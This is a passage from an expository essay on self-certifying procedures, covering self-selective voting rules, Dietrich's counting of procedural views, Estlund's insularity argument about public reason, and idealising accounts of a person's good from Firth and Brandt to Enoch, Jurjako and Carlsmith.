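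A dictatorship passes its own test. If Dora is the dictator, the library goes to the site she likes best. When the group uses her dictatorship to choose a rule, only her ranking of the rules matters, and no rival rule can give her a better site than her favourite. This is a pure case of self-certification, because her preferences decide both where the library goes and whether they should decide it.

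Without the unanimity condition, an even stranger rule would pass. *Selection closedness and scoring correspondences* (2024) restates the earlier result that a universally self-selective rule must be either dictatorial or anti-dictatorial. An anti-dictatorial rule always picks the option that one particular person likes least. Applied to a list of rules that includes itself, it picks the one with the worst result for her. No rule can give her a worse result than the anti-dictatorial rule, so it picks itself, just as a dictatorial rule does.

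Referendums on voting systems usually compare the existing rule with a single alternative. In *Binary Self-Selective Voting Rules*, Hermida-Rivera (2025) proved that a neutral rule passes all such one-on-one contests exactly when it passes Koray's original test. Dictatorship is again the only neutral and unanimous rule that always passes.

Limiting which rival rules may compete makes more difference. In *Self-Selective Social Choice Functions*, Koray and Slinko (2006) added a constitution that excludes inefficient rules and found that some rules other than dictatorship could then always select themselves. But as with filters for preferences, the result depends partly on what someone chose to exclude, in this case whoever writes the constitution.

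Voters in Koray's theorem rank rules only by their results in the case at hand, so the theorem does not show that every decent voting rule is incoherent. The four who want the library in the park would vote for plurality even if they thought runoffs were fairer. If a society dropped plurality because of such a vote, the vote would show that a majority wanted a different site, but it would not show that plurality was unfair.

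### Counting views about procedure

People also have opinions about which procedure is right, and these can conflict with the outcome they want. Someone may believe a runoff is the right procedure and still regret that it will defeat her favourite site. Dietrich's *How to reach legitimate decisions when the procedure is controversial* (2005) uses these opinions to reach a decision when the group can't agree on a procedure.

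Each person states what she wants and which procedure she judges to be right. Someone then works out what each procedure would decide, given what everybody wants, and the group adopts the decision that the most people's procedures support. In symbols, if *x* lists everyone's wishes and *f<sub>i</sub>* is the procedure that person *i* judges to be right, the legitimacy of a decision *y* is

*L*(*y*) = the number of people *i* for whom *f<sub>i</sub>*(*x*) = *y*.

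Suppose five people in a group of nine favour a change, A, and four favour the status quo, B. Their views about procedure are as follows.

| Procedure judged right | People who judge it right | Decision it gives |
|---|---|---|
| Simple majority | 4 | A |
| Two-thirds majority for any change | 3 | B |
| Unanimity for any change | 2 | B |

A two-thirds majority of nine is six, so five votes are not enough. B therefore has a legitimacy of 5 and A a legitimacy of 4, and the group keeps the status quo although most members want the change. If the group first elected a procedure by plurality, simple majority would win with four votes, and the group would adopt A. Dietrich's method does not require the group to elect a procedure. Where more than half the group agree on one, his method gives the same decision as that procedure.

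At least one person in the example wants A but believes in a procedure that leads to B. If she claimed to believe in simple majorities, A would win five to four. Dietrich accepts that his method is highly open to manipulation. He suggests asking people about procedure once for a whole class of decisions, before they know which procedure will suit them.

Even if people answer honestly, the method still needs a justification. Dietrich starts from the premise that a group's own judgements about procedure should determine how it turns its members' wishes into a decision. He calls this premise Procedural Autonomy and treats it as an assumption. It has some support, since people may refuse to cooperate with a procedure they think is wrong, and outsiders may have no right to impose their own. He also mentions objections, for example that people may know too little about procedures or judge them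 only by self-interest.

Dietrich adds several conditions to get from the premise to his method. It mustn't matter who submitted which procedure, extra support for a decision must count in its favour, and the method must not favour any option in advance. He proves that counting as in the example is the only way to meet them all, so anyone who rejects the method must reject the premise or at least one of the conditions. A monarchist could reject the first condition, because he thinks the queen's view about procedure matters more than his neighbours' views. Dietrich says that a group that wants a monarchy gets one, but his method decides this by counting every member's view equally.

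The method also leaves out some of what people think about procedure. One of Dietrich's referees pointed out that a group of democrats might not approve of a benevolent dictator who always did what the majority wanted. He would make the decisions they think right, but they also care how he makes them. People may also have views about how to handle disagreement over procedures. Suppose all nine in the example think that a divided group should first elect a procedure and then follow it, which leads to A. If those views were counted in Dietrich's way, A would win by nine to nil. His method still gives B, because it counts only their views about how to turn wishes into decisions.

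Dietrich could count views of this higher kind too, but people might then disagree about how to count them. He argues against looking for agreement at ever higher levels, since choosing among procedures is often harder than the original problem and the search could go on forever. His method is better understood as a stopping point that needs little agreement about procedures but depends on a judgement that everyone's view about them should have equal weight.

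### If power must be acceptable to everyone, so must that rule

Some philosophers rely on acceptance more directly. In *Political Liberalism* (1993), Rawls held that the use of political power on fundamental matters is proper only if all reasonable citizens can accept the principles behind it, whatever their religion or philosophy. Truth alone doesn't qualify a principle. Even a government that had found the one true religion couldn't base its constitution on it, because reasonable people belong to other religions or none.

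Estlund (1998), in *The Insularity of the Reasonable*, points out that this requirement seems to apply to itself, because anyone who uses it to defend a constitution is relying on a controversial moral principle. Estlund calls exempting it dogmatic, since the exemption would give one moral view authority over people who conscientiously reject it. Self-application isn't a fault in itself, because a requirement of universal acceptance can pass its own test if everyone accepts it. If it fails, it may still be true, but nobody may use it to justify political power.

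The requirement can't be that everyone must accept a principle, because cruel or deluded people could then block any law. It has to specify whose acceptance matters. In later work, Estlund calls these people *qualified* and says they have *rejection rights*, meaning that a principle is unusable if they can't accept it. He shows that applying the requirement to itself severely limits who the qualified people can be. They must all accept the requirement, under which only their acceptance matters. So each of them must recognise the rejection rights of everyone in the group and of no one outside it. Estlund calls such a group *insular*.

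A group is insular if each member recognises the rejection rights of all and only its members. Redheads are not insular, and most of them would find it absurd to say that political principles need only be acceptable to all redheads. A closed religious sect might be insular, and Estlund's example is the Branch Davidians. If they were, a requirement that principles be acceptable to all Branch Davidians, and only to them, would pass its own test. So would a requirement naming reasonable citizens, if they were insular too. Like the gambler's two self-consistent verdicts, each requirement would be approved by the people it names.

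The test can even favour the less tolerant group. Suppose Ada and Bo think that all four people on an island should have rejection rights, while Cai and Dee think that only Cai and Dee should. The group of four isn't insular, because Cai and Dee don't recognise Ada and Bo. Ada and Bo aren't an insular pair either, because they also recognise Cai and Dee. The only insular group is Cai and Dee.

Estlund concludes that defenders of political liberalism must claim that their requirement is true, not merely that reasonable people accept it. Rawls had wanted to avoid claims of truth in politics because they divide people. Estlund makes an exception only for the requirement itself, which must be both true and acceptable to the qualified. Other principles used in political argument need only be acceptable to them. He uses "true" in a thin sense, in which "murder is wrong" is true if murder is wrong,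 so nobody has to settle what moral truth is.

He defends this special treatment by comparing the requirement to a law that lets regulations rest on the findings of the US Food and Drug Administration. If the agency finds that smoking causes cancer, an official may treat the finding as correct even if she privately doubts it. But she can't treat the law itself in the same way unless a further law authorises it. At some point, someone has to hold that a rule really does give the findings their authority.

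This gives Estlund an independent standard in principle, since the truth about who has rejection rights does not depend on who claims them. But it gives no way to find that truth, and a Branch Davidian can also say that his version is the true one. Estlund admits this, but replies that knowing the two claims are not equally good still has value. He is right that people who take a side must think the other side mistaken. But they need reasons for thinking so, and insularity can't be one of them, because both groups are insular.

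### How wide the circle should be

Estlund assumes that reasonable people could form an insular group, but Lister (2010) doubts this in *Liberal Foundations of Democratic Authority*. He imagines moral and political views arranged along a line, where the people who hold each view treat those with nearby views as qualified.

Suppose, for example, that the views are numbered 1 to 9 and the holders of each view recognise everyone within two steps. If the qualified group runs from 3 to 7, people at 3 recognise those from 1 to 5, so they don't recognise the members at 6 and 7. If the group runs only from 4 to 6, its members all recognise each other, but people at 4 also recognise those at 2 and 3, who are outside it. No group on this line is insular.

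The group from 3 to 7 could be insular only if people at 3 recognised those at 7, four steps away, but not their neighbours at 2. That would be odd if recognition depends on how similar people's views are. It would be less odd if qualification were all-or-nothing, or if people's standards did not depend on their own position. Lister thinks both unlikely. Willingness to see things from other people's point of view, for instance, comes in degrees, and barely reasonable people probably have different ideas about reasonableness from fully reasonable people.

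Estlund could avoid the problem by counting people as qualified only if they accept the correct account of who is qualified. All qualified people would then accept it, but Lister objects that this makes their acceptance true by definition. It is an open question whether everyone who believes that people are free and equal would also accept a particular requirement about political power, so their acceptance would tell us something. But if accepting the requirement is a condition of being qualified, nobody qualified can reject it, and Estlund has exempted part of it from the test, which is dogmatic by his own standard.

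Lister adds that qualified people must also agree on what happens when they disagree. A rule of unanimity needs a default, and here the default is that the state doesn't use its power. But people can reasonably disagree about what that means. A law against domestic violence makes the state more active, since it can now punish a man who beats his wife. It also makes the state less active in one respect, because the state no longer treats a neighbour who pulls the man away as committing assault. People can also disagree about whether to judge redistributive taxes separately or as part of a whole system of property. If every doctrine behind the use of power must be acceptable to all qualified people, the choice of default must be acceptable to them too.

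Lister considers ways to avoid self-application, and each has a drawback. One is to require that everyone can accept each law, whether or not they share the same reasons for doing so. This requirement applies to laws and not to moral principles, so it doesn't apply to itself. But a law that almost everyone supports could fail because a few reasonable people have private grounds for rejecting it. Another way is to require only that a law have a plausible defence based on values that all reasonable people share, even if they disagree about how to weigh them. Lister finds this more promising, but Estlund can't adopt it without weakening his claim that every doctrine used in the justification must be acceptable to all.

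### Whether the requirement defeats itself

In a 2002 paper, the philosopher Steven Wall asked directly whether public justification is self-defeating. Bespalov (2021), in *Against Public Reason's Alleged Self-Defeat*, sets out the objection in this form:

1. Laws backed by force are legitimate only if their justification rests on reasons that all may reasonably be expected to accept.
2. Because people disagree deeply, the justification of this principle does not rest on such reasons.
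3. The principle must meet the standard that it sets.
4. So the principle is illegitimate.

The conclusion follows from the premises, so a defender has to reject the second or third. Jonathan Quong rejects the second because he thinks reasonable people accept freedom, equality and fairness, and that anyone who accepts these values is committed to the principle. But critics such as Wall and Joseph Raz accept broadly liberal values and still reject the principle. Bajaj (2017), in *Self-defeat and the foundations of public reason*, argues that public reason liberals should not exclude people who weigh freedom, equality and fairness in a plausible way. If he is right, a defender can't secure agreement by calling Wall unreasonable.

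According to Bespalov, the usual argument for the principle provides a stronger basis for the second premise. The principle's defenders say that respect for others as free and equal citizens requires giving them reasons they can accept. Some religious people may think the pious deserve more respect than blasphemers, and communitarians may give the interests of a community more weight. Others could accept equal respect but think it calls for telling fellow citizens one's real reasons and trusting them to respond. This last group would reject the principle because of the value that is supposed to support it.

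Bajaj rejects the third premise. According to Bespalov, Bajaj holds that the principle is a basic principle of political morality that sets a standard for the rules a state imposes. Because the principle isn't one of those rules, it doesn't have to meet the standard. Similarly, a requirement that bridges carry forty tonnes applies only to bridges. This is often the right reply to the charge that a principle defeats itself.

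The comparison is weaker when someone uses the principle as a reason for a law. Suppose one group supports a religious law, and another wants to repeal it solely because it fails the test of public justification. The law's supporters can reply that they don't accept the test. Wall holds that people can't cleanly separate arguing for such a test from using it to justify political arrangements. Bajaj answers that the principle isn't one of the reasons justifying the laws that pass it. A law against theft, for instance, can rest on people's interest in keeping what they own. His answer works for that law, but it helps less when people want to enforce the principle itself.

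Bespalov argues that if the principle can never become law, ignoring it must always remain legal. Bajaj's defenders can still argue for the principle in each election, but several countries wrote the separation of church and state into their constitutions so that citizens wouldn't have to defend it again after every election.

Kevin Vallier accepts that the principle applies to itself but weakens the test. He thinks its rejection would matter only if a vital law, such as one protecting a basic right, could not be justified without it. That will rarely happen, because people have many other reasons for supporting such laws and most have never heard of the principle. This is a sensible account of how much damage disagreement would do, but it also suggests the principle does little to justify the most important laws.

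Bespalov himself argues that the principle passes its own test. He distinguishes people who see politics as competition from those who see it as war. Competitors accept the principle because they think it wrong to impose their morality on others through the state. Combatants reject it because they think politics is about winning power for their moral vision. When competitors enforce the principle against combatants, they are fighting a war the combatants have made unavoidable, and Bespalov thinks even combatants may reasonably be expected to accept this justification.

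A combatant might well accept that his opponents have to fight back. But he could accept the same about any opponent, including one who wanted to impose a rival religion, so his acceptance does little to show that the principle is better than that religion. Many people also fall between the two groups. Someone may want a ban on cruelty to animals for moral reasons that not everyone shares, but still believe in free elections and respect the result when she loses. Bespalov can treat her as at war with her neighbours only if he assumes that his line between competition and war is right, which she is likely to dispute.

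### Where the choice of judges is hidden

Each defence so far depends on who counts as reasonable, qualified or at war. Besch (2018), in *On justification, idealization, and discursive purchase*, explains how easily people can overlook that choice. Theorists who treat acceptance as a source of justification must decide which acceptances are *authoritative*, meaning that they help to justify something. They can do this openly, by stating that only reasonable acceptances count, or indirectly, by seeking acceptance only from reasonable people.

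Suppose a town of 100 people is deciding whether to build a road across an old burial ground. Thirty residents object because they believe the road would disturb the dead, and the council considers this belief unreasonable. The council could report that it set aside thirty residents' objections, or that all seventy reasonable residents agree. Both reports describe the same decision, but the second sounds like a consensus, so its readers need to know how the council decided to exclude the other thirty.

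Besch also shows that giving people a formal say need not give them much influence. He imagines a woman called Betty and her ideal twin, Better Betty, who is perfectly reasonable and well informed. Under one arrangement, if Betty coherently rejects a proposal after a minimum of critical thought, her rejection counts against it. Under another, her rejection counts only if Better Betty would reject the proposal too. Both arrangements are supposed to make the proposal's validity depend on Betty's acceptance, but the second gives her hardly any influence whenever she and her twin disagree. Besch uses the term *discursive purchase* for the influence that people have as they actually are.

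The same standard can give different groups unequal influence. If members of a dominant group already argue in the approved way, their objections will usually count as they stand, while the views of a marginal group may be questioned or laundered first. In the town with the burial ground, a resident who worries about traffic can speak as she normally does, but one who worries about the dead must restate her objection in other terms for it to count.

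Besch proposes that a standard asks too much of people if it leaves them no recognised way to reject what they are committed to rejecting. This is a useful check on the theories above because it tests whether anyone outside the approving group could have changed the result. Estlund's quick way out does badly on this check, since people who reject his account of who is qualified lose their standing by rejecting it.

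Besch does not claim that the lowest standard is always best. If any objection counts as long as the objector thinks it reasonable, a bigot's objection may count too, and others can reasonably complain that the standard is too lax. His case for a minimum rests on Rawls's view that people see themselves as sources of valid claims in their own right. In later work, Wall instead prefers to ask what highly idealised versions of citizens would accept. This would make justification depend less on people's mistakes, but it would leave Betty relying on Better Betty to speak for her.

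## What a better-informed self would want

In Besch's example, Better Betty decides whether Betty's objections count. Many philosophers give an improved self a larger role. On the *idealising view*, something is good for a person if and only if, and because, she would favour it after a specified improvement, such as learning all the facts. Harsanyi's appeal to true preferences is a version of this view.

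Sobel's *Subjectivism and Idealization* (2009) describes a woman who desperately wants to marry her high-school sweetheart and doesn't know that they are incompatible. If she knew what the marriage would be like, she presumably wouldn't want it. Two philosophers could agree about that and still disagree about why the marriage would be bad for her. One thinks it would be bad anyway, and that her informed self merely recognises this. The other holds the idealising view, that it would be bad because her informed self would be averse to it.

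If the informed self detects what is good, its opinion is evidence and can be wrong, as a doctor's can. The idealising view instead defines a person's good as what their informed self would want, which leaves no independent standard by which that self could be mistaken. The definition therefore depends on how the improvement from actual to informed self is described. It is circular if the description includes having good values, but if the description leaves out something important, the informed self's mistakes become part of the person's good.

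### Describing the improvement without value words

Roderick Firth addressed this danger in "Ethical Absolutism and the Ideal Observer" (1952), which is about right and wrong rather than a person's own good. Roughly, he proposed that an act is right if any ideal observer would react to it in a certain way. This observer knows every non-ethical fact, can imagine them all vividly, has no special interest in or feelings about particular people, is consistent, and is otherwise a normal human being. Firth allowed no ethical terms in this description, because defining the observer as virtuous, or as knowing what is right, would make the analysis circular.

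Firth even avoided the word "relevant" in describing what the ideal observer knows. He argued that to call a fact irrelevant to a theft is to say that an ideal observer would react in the same way without knowing it. Defining the observer as someone who knows the relevant facts is therefore circular. Firth instead made the observer omniscient, although it seems excessive to require an observer to know how many beetles live in Peru before judging a theft.

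His rule keeps ethical words out of the description, but it doesn't explain why the observer should have these traits. A dispassionate observer has no special love for her own children, and someone who thinks parents should put their children first may trust a loving observer more. Choosing a dispassionate observer to settle right and wrong may therefore itself be an ethical decision, even though "dispassionate" is a psychological term. Another objection, which Richard Brandt made in 1955, is that two observers who fitted the whole description might react differently.

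Brandt later offered his own test in *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979). He called a desire rational if it would survive *cognitive psychotherapy*, in which a person repeatedly brings relevant information to mind, with ideal vividness and at an appropriate time. Suppose a man avoids all dogs because one bit him when he was four. To undergo the therapy, he would picture how rarely dogs bite whenever he met one. If enough of this would make his aversion fade, the aversion is irrational. Brandt described the process as value-free because nobody praises, rewards or lectures the man.

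Brandt accepted that a desire would count as rational if no amount of information could remove it, even if it came from a childhood accident. A convert's devotion would also count if recruiters had instilled it firmly enough, because Brandt required only that a desire survive exposure to facts and logic.

Brandt also had a way around Firth's difficulty with "relevant". He counted information as relevant if thinking about it would make a difference to what the person wants. This causal test counts too much information as relevant. In *Wise Choices, Apt Feelings* (1990), Allan Gibbard imagined that vividly picturing other people's insides might make someone too disgusted to eat in company. The information is true and changes what the person wants, but it hardly shows that dining with friends is bad for them. Brandt could exclude it only by distinguishing good effects of information from bad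 ones.

"Appropriate time" raises a similar question. A woman who thinks about heart disease in a bakery, and about the taste of cake only after dinner, may lose her desire for cake. If she swapped the two thoughts, she might keep it. She considers the same facts either way, and she may need an opinion about cake to say which timing is appropriate.

Peter Railton (1986) treats the improved self as an adviser. On his view, a person's good is what a fully and vividly informed version of her, free of mistakes in reasoning, would want her actual self to want. In his example, a traveller named Lonnie feels ill and craves milk, not knowing that he is dehydrated and that milk would make him worse. The informed Lonnie would want the actual Lonnie to drink clear fluids.

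Treating the improved self as an adviser avoids a mistake that can come from copying what that self would do. *Revisiting Normative Reasons from a Naturalistic Point of View* (Jurjako, 2026) explains this with Michael Smith's example of a squash player who loses so badly that he wants to hit his opponent with his racket. If he were calm, he would go over and shake her hand. But if he tried that while angry, he might hit her, so a sensible adviser would tell him to leave the court politely.

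An adviser has to care about the person she advises, though, and full information doesn't guarantee that. Sobel pointed out in a 1994 paper that a vastly improved self might see her ordinary life as most people see life after severe brain damage, and wish her actual self dead. Requiring the adviser to be sympathetic prevents this, but it adds a trait other than information.

### Surveying every possible life

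David Velleman questioned the phrase "ideally vivid" in "Brandt's Definition of 'Good'" (1988). People can represent the same facts in many ways, which may affect their desires differently. A patient might read that nine out of ten people survive an operation, see a photograph of one who didn't, or hear a survivor describe her grandchildren. None of these is false, and there is no neutral scale for deciding which represents the risk ideally. Thomas, whose decision about surgery depended on which facts his doctor stressed, would have the same trouble if his informed self had to decide how vividly to picture each fact.

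Showing him every representation might not help. If he saw them one at a time, the last might affect him most. If he saw them all at once, the result might depend on how many he could attend to. An account of well-being that relies on vividness needs to specify these details, and each choice could change what is good for him.

Sobel, in a 1994 paper, and Connie Rosati, in a 1995 paper, raised a further problem. Knowing what a life is like may require living it, but living some lives prevents a person from knowing what others are like. In Sobel's example, someone who has already been kissed can't find out what a different first kiss would have been like. Similarly, a woman who has sampled city life can no longer experience a sheltered village life as someone who knows nothing else does.

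In 1994 Sobel also considered an adviser who lives each life, forgets it before starting the next, and finally remembers them all. She would avoid carrying experience from one life into another, but she would still have to compare the lives afterwards. Someone who suddenly recovered memories of thousands of lives would be in a very strange state, and it isn't clear why her preferences in that state should count. If the self living each life judged instead, those selves could disagree, as the two Nadias did.

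Rosati stressed that character affects what a person can appreciate. An adviser would need a nun's devotion to understand convent life fully, and a gambler's love of risk to understand the casino. She can hardly have both characters fully at once. If she has neither, she misses something about each life, and if she alternates between them, it is unclear which character should make the comparison. Rosati also asked why an actual person should care what such a changed being wants.

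These objections are strongest when someone is comparing whole lives. Lonnie's adviser needs to know about dehydration but not what it is like to be a monk, so a partly informed adviser can be useful. However, a theory that defines a person's good in terms of full information works only if such information is possible, at least in principle.

### Improving a watch that sets the time

Even a perfectly described improvement in someone's attitudes would still need a justification. In *Why idealize?*, Enoch (2005) asks why anyone who thinks attitudes create value should prefer improved attitudes to actual ones. He compares improving attitudes to replacing a watch's battery, which makes sense because a weak battery may make the watch show the wrong time. But if the watch's reading determined the time, any reading would be right, and the battery wouldn't matter.

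His argument against the idealising view runs roughly as follows.

1. People normally improve a procedure because better conditions help it match a truth that doesn't depend on it.
2. On the idealising view, there is no truth about a person's good apart from what her improved self would favour.
3. So the normal reason for improving a procedure doesn't apply.
4. No other reason fits the idea that a person's own attitudes make things good for her.
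5. So the idealisation is ad hoc, a repair that gives the verdicts its defenders already wanted.

The second premise just states the view, so most of the dispute is about the fourth. Enoch considers several other reasons for the improvement and rejects them. One is that it might give more plausible verdicts. He replies that many theories could do that, and that plausible verdicts alone don't explain why the improved attitudes matter. Enoch thinks people trust calm and informed judgements more because they assume, rightly or wrongly, that calm and information reveal values that exist anyway.

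Enoch exempts from his argument philosophers who think ordinary talk about value is mistaken and want to revise it. Sobel points out that several leading idealisers, including Brandt and Railton, offered their theories in this spirit. The exemption therefore limits the argument's scope.

Sobel's main reply is that idealisers can justify idealising by appealing to accuracy. Someone who wants an option because she has a false idea of it doesn't, in a sense, want the option as it really is. An informed desire is more truly a desire for its object. This also explains why Henry Sidgwick wanted the person to have a "perfect forecast, emotional as well as intellectual" of what getting the option would be like.

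Sobel illustrates this with an ice-cream tasting. The tasters clean their palates, arrive equally hungry and try the flavours in different orders, and the organisers can run the test without knowing which flavour a taster has. These precautions make sense even though the organisers have no independent view of which flavour each taster should like best. The independent facts that the procedure reveals are about how the flavours taste, so whether a flavour is good for a taster can still depend on what she wants.

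He adds that anyone who wanted to rig a theory would be unlikely to choose a fully informed judge, since critics complain that nobody can find out what such a judge would want. He also denies that subjectivists, who hold that a person's desires ground her good, should start from actual desires. Enoch thinks that only actual desires give a person the close connection to her good that subjectivists want. Sobel replies that people often feel alienated from their actual desires, while few visitors to a town feel alienated when locals tell them which restaurant would suit them.

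Enoch replied in *Idealizing Still Not Off the Hook* by asking again why only some of our responses should count if our responses make things valuable. Sobel's appeal to accuracy justifies telling the woman about her sweetheart, but it justifies making her calm, sympathetic or consistent only if these help her to see what the marriage would be like. Sobel concedes that an idealisation loses this rationale to the extent that it can't provide an accurate forecast.

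Another doubt is whether information should have authority over what someone wants for its own sake. An ice-cream taster presumably wants to enjoy herself all along, so tasting only shows her which flavour is the best means to that end. A referee suggested this objection to Sobel, who replied that Enoch can't use it, because Enoch thinks that even someone who counts only actual desires for ends must explain why the rest don't count. This reply works against Enoch, but other critics can still raise the objection.

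### Colours and normal conditions

Jurjako (2024), in *Normative reasons from a naturalistic point of view*, answers Enoch by comparing reasons for action to colour. On his account, a fact is a reason for someone to act if and only if she is disposed to act on it in conditions where she is rational. He likens this to the theory that red things are those that look red in normal conditions. One argument for that theory is that physically different mixtures of light can look exactly the same, so the colours people see don't match wavelengths neatly. Jurjako insists only that the theory is respectable, not that it is true.

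Suppose someone sees a car under orange street lights and is inclined to call it blue. When she realises that the light is odd, she withholds judgement until she can see the car in normal light. This is sensible even if colours depend on how things look to people, because her first reaction can be mistaken if the car's colour depends on reactions in other conditions. Likewise, a man who drinks from a glass of petrol because he thinks it is gin is wrong about his reasons, since he would not drink it if he knew. Jurjako thinks idealisation is justified because it allows for such mistakes.

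The comparison shows that Enoch's third premise needs more support. If people's reactions under certain conditions determine the truth, people in other conditions have a good reason to seek those conditions. Similarly, if a watch determined what time it was, but only when fully charged, we would have a good reason to charge it. But this assumes that reactions under those conditions do determine the truth, and Enoch is asking why they would.

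Daylight is a reasonable standard for judging colour. Jurjako suggests that colour vision helped our ancestors identify things such as food and mates, and did so most reliably in daylight. The choice of standard also has little effect on how people live. A society that used orange street lights as its standard would describe some cars differently but could otherwise live as we do. But a person who relied on what she wants when calm might lead a very different life than if she relied on what she wants when passionate, and evolution doesn't settle which wants she should trust.

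Jurjako tries to keep his favoured conditions modest. A rational person, on his account, avoids acting and thinking in ways that defeat her own concerns, and takes in information reliably. But he doesn't claim to define rationality without any evaluative terms, and he allows people to revise their idea of it together, so his account meets Firth's standard only in part.

Voin Milevski, one of the critics to whom Jurjako was replying, objected that the account is circular. If correct judgements about reasons are those a rational person would endorse, nothing independent seems to separate them from incorrect ones. Jurjako answers that his formula describes what makes something a reason, not how to identify reasons. An account of green as what looks green in normal light isn't harmfully circular, because scientific evidence about vision supports it and people can check the light. The reply works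 as long as someone can recognise a rational person without first deciding which reasons are good.

Sun (2026), in *Why Endorse Response-Dependent Theories?*, doubts that people should revise their ideas about reasons as readily as their ideas about colour. People may have the concept of a moral reason because they want to say that some things matter whatever anyone wants. A revised concept that drops this idea may no longer serve its purpose. Jurjako replies that whether people would stop caring about morality is an empirical question, and he expects they wouldn't, because living by shared rules is so useful to them.

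Jurjako also argues that no revision may be needed, since studies suggest that ordinary people are not clearly committed to values independent of everyone's attitudes. These studies often ask participants whether two people who disagree about a moral issue could both be right. Sun objects that participants who say yes may be imagining that the two are in different situations. Jurjako replies that neutral answers would still fail to support Enoch's claim about ordinary thought. That is fair, but they wouldn't support the idealising view either.

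A simpler view might do without an improved self. Reitsma (2026), in *Proceduralist Subjectivism and the Phenomenology of Practical Life*, argues that reasons can rest on a person's actual basic desires. According to Jurjako's summary, Reitsma says the man shouldn't drink the petrol because it won't satisfy his actual desire for gin. Reitsma also warns that idealisation can destroy the desire that matters. If the man thought hard about dishonest waiters, he might become too frightened to drink in a bar again, but that wouldn't show he had no reason to want a gin now.

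Jurjako replies that Reitsma is idealising too, since the advisable thing for the man to do is what a better-informed person would advise. This seems to stretch the idea of idealising, because the glass contains petrol whether or not anyone imagines an adviser. Jurjako's stronger reply is that people sometimes revise even their most basic desires after reflection, so Reitsma needs to explain why the desires they start with should be decisive.

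Dorsey argues that critics and defenders of idealisation have both overlooked the different roles it can play. It can be used to correct a false belief about a glass, or to decide what someone should want for its own sake. Facts about the glass are enough to correct the belief, but an improved self with new basic desires has authority only if she acquired them in the right way.

### Who chooses the procedure

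The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who has himself been drawn to the idealising view, asks how anyone could identify the right procedure for producing an improved self. He imagines a novel that contains no falsehoods or errors in logic but regularly turns its readers into egoists. An altruist learns that it would have the same effect on her. On the idealising view, selfishness is good for her if her improved self has read the novel, but generosity may be if it hasn't. She can already predict that she would praise the book afterwards, but that doesn't tell her whether it would enlighten or brainwash her.

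We could choose without referring to her attitudes at all, for instance by requiring full information. Someone who knew everything couldn't put off a decision in the hope of learning more about the world. On this proposal, the altruist has to read the novel, or at least learn everything it could teach her.

Carlsmith objects that full information would turn a person into something alien. He pictures a version of himself with a brain the size of a galaxy, whose ideal world is full of tiny mirror-like machines bouncing light around. The enlarged self says that the machines compute something a bit like happiness, though probably not conscious, and that filling the world with happy puppies instead would be a terrible mistake. The ordinary Carlsmith can't tell whether this being has seen something precious or gone mad. People could in principle enlarge an ant's mind in the same way, but few would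 conclude that the enlarged mind's values were what the ant had really valued.

Full information may not lead to a single result either. The altruist might become an egoist if she read the novel before working in a hospice, but remain an altruist if she worked in the hospice first. She also can't determine from facts alone which of two conflicting ends to give up. Someone could stipulate that she is also calm or empathetic, or that many copies of her debate and then vote. But that person has to choose the traits and the voting rules, and Carlsmith doubts that anyone can justify the choice without relying on value judgements.

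Another way is to let the altruist's actual attitudes determine what kind of improved self should have authority. Carlsmith's example is coherent extrapolated volition, a proposal by the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky that refers partly to what people would want if they were more like the people they wished they were. If the altruist doesn't want to become someone who has read the novel, her improved self won't have read it.

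This respects her present self, but she may have conflicting views about how to improve. If she trusts argument on some days and feeling on others, her attitudes don't determine a single procedure. Carlsmith says that telling her to use the procedure she thinks best is like telling a group that can't agree on a voting rule to choose one by voting under the best rule.

Using a woman's actual attitudes gives her views about procedures an authority that her other desires lack. She may want a colleague to fail and wish she didn't, which raises Watson's question about why the second desire should outrank the first. Her views about procedures also become impossible to criticise. If she is happy to stare at a hypnotic pattern and adopt whatever values it gives her, then on this proposal those values are good for her. People sometimes reject a way of thinking because it would make them give up something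 they cherish, and the proposal doesn't allow for that.

Rosati proposed a partial remedy in a 1996 paper. As Sobel describes it, the relevant desires are those a person would have under conditions that she finds authoritative when sober and aware. This rules out a procedure chosen while drunk, but it wouldn't rule out one that a sober convert had learned from her recruiters.

The remaining option is to use the attitudes the altruist would have after the improvement. If this means that the right procedure is the one she would choose after going through the right procedure, nobody can apply it. A more useful reading is that a procedure is acceptable if she would endorse it after going through it. Suppose the altruist is considering three procedures, with these invented results.

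| Procedure | What she values afterwards | Procedure she then endorses |
|---|---|---|
| Reading the novel | Her own interests | Reading the novel |
| A year's work in a hospice | Helping others | A year's work in a hospice |
| A debating club | Helping others | A year's work in a hospice |

The novel and the hospice would each leave her approving of the process that shaped her values, so both verdicts are self-consistent in the sense used in earlier examples. The debating club would not, even though it would leave her with the same values as the hospice. Requiring self-consistency therefore means accepting the procedure she fears is brainwashing and rejecting one that may be sound.

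Carlsmith objects that self-approval is too easy to achieve. Anyone who can brainwash a person into wanting as many paperclips as possible can probably also make her see the brainwashing as an awakening. Her new values even give her some reason to endorse it, since it taught her to pursue what she now thinks is worth pursuing.

He considers combining actual and idealised attitudes by adding checks. Ten copies of the altruist might think for a thousand years, and take only steps that ten further copies would approve after another thousand years. But he can't see why it should be ten copies and not a hundred, or why nobody should check the second group. A person with limited time can stop somewhere sensible, but the idealising view demands more, because the output of the chosen procedure is supposed to be what makes things good, and every procedure he specifies seems to leave room for a better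 one.

### When the procedures disagree

None of this would matter much if every sensible procedure led to the same values. The altruist might become more generous after the hospice and the debating club, and even the novel's effect might fade after further reading. Carlsmith thinks such convergence is possible but gives no general reason to expect it. The order in which people encounter ideas often seems to affect what they come to care about.

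A person's better-informed selves might also agree for a bad reason. Carlsmith imagines an idea that takes over every version of himself on the way to full information, whatever precautions they take. Someone who believes in independent values could say that all these selves were wrong, but an idealiser who defines a person's good by what such selves agree on can't, unless she excludes the idea in advance.

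Betting that the procedures converge makes sense for someone with no firm convictions. If they do converge, she would miss her real good by ignoring them, and if they don't, no answer is better than another, so she loses nothing by following one. But if they don't converge and the altruist follows one that ends in egoism, she gives up helping people for an answer that other procedures would have contradicted.

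Another reply counts only what all admissible procedures agree on. If *A* is the set of admissible procedures, then

*x* is better for her than *y* if, for every procedure *p* in *A*, she would prefer *x* to *y* after *p*.

Suppose the altruist can give her savings to a malaria charity, buy a piano, or spend the afternoon eating bricks. After the hospice or the debating club, she would rank them in that order. After reading the novel, she would put the piano first, the charity second and the bricks last. If all three procedures are admissible, the rule ranks eating bricks as worst for her but does not rank the charity and the piano against each other. If the novel is inadmissible, the rule ranks the charity first.

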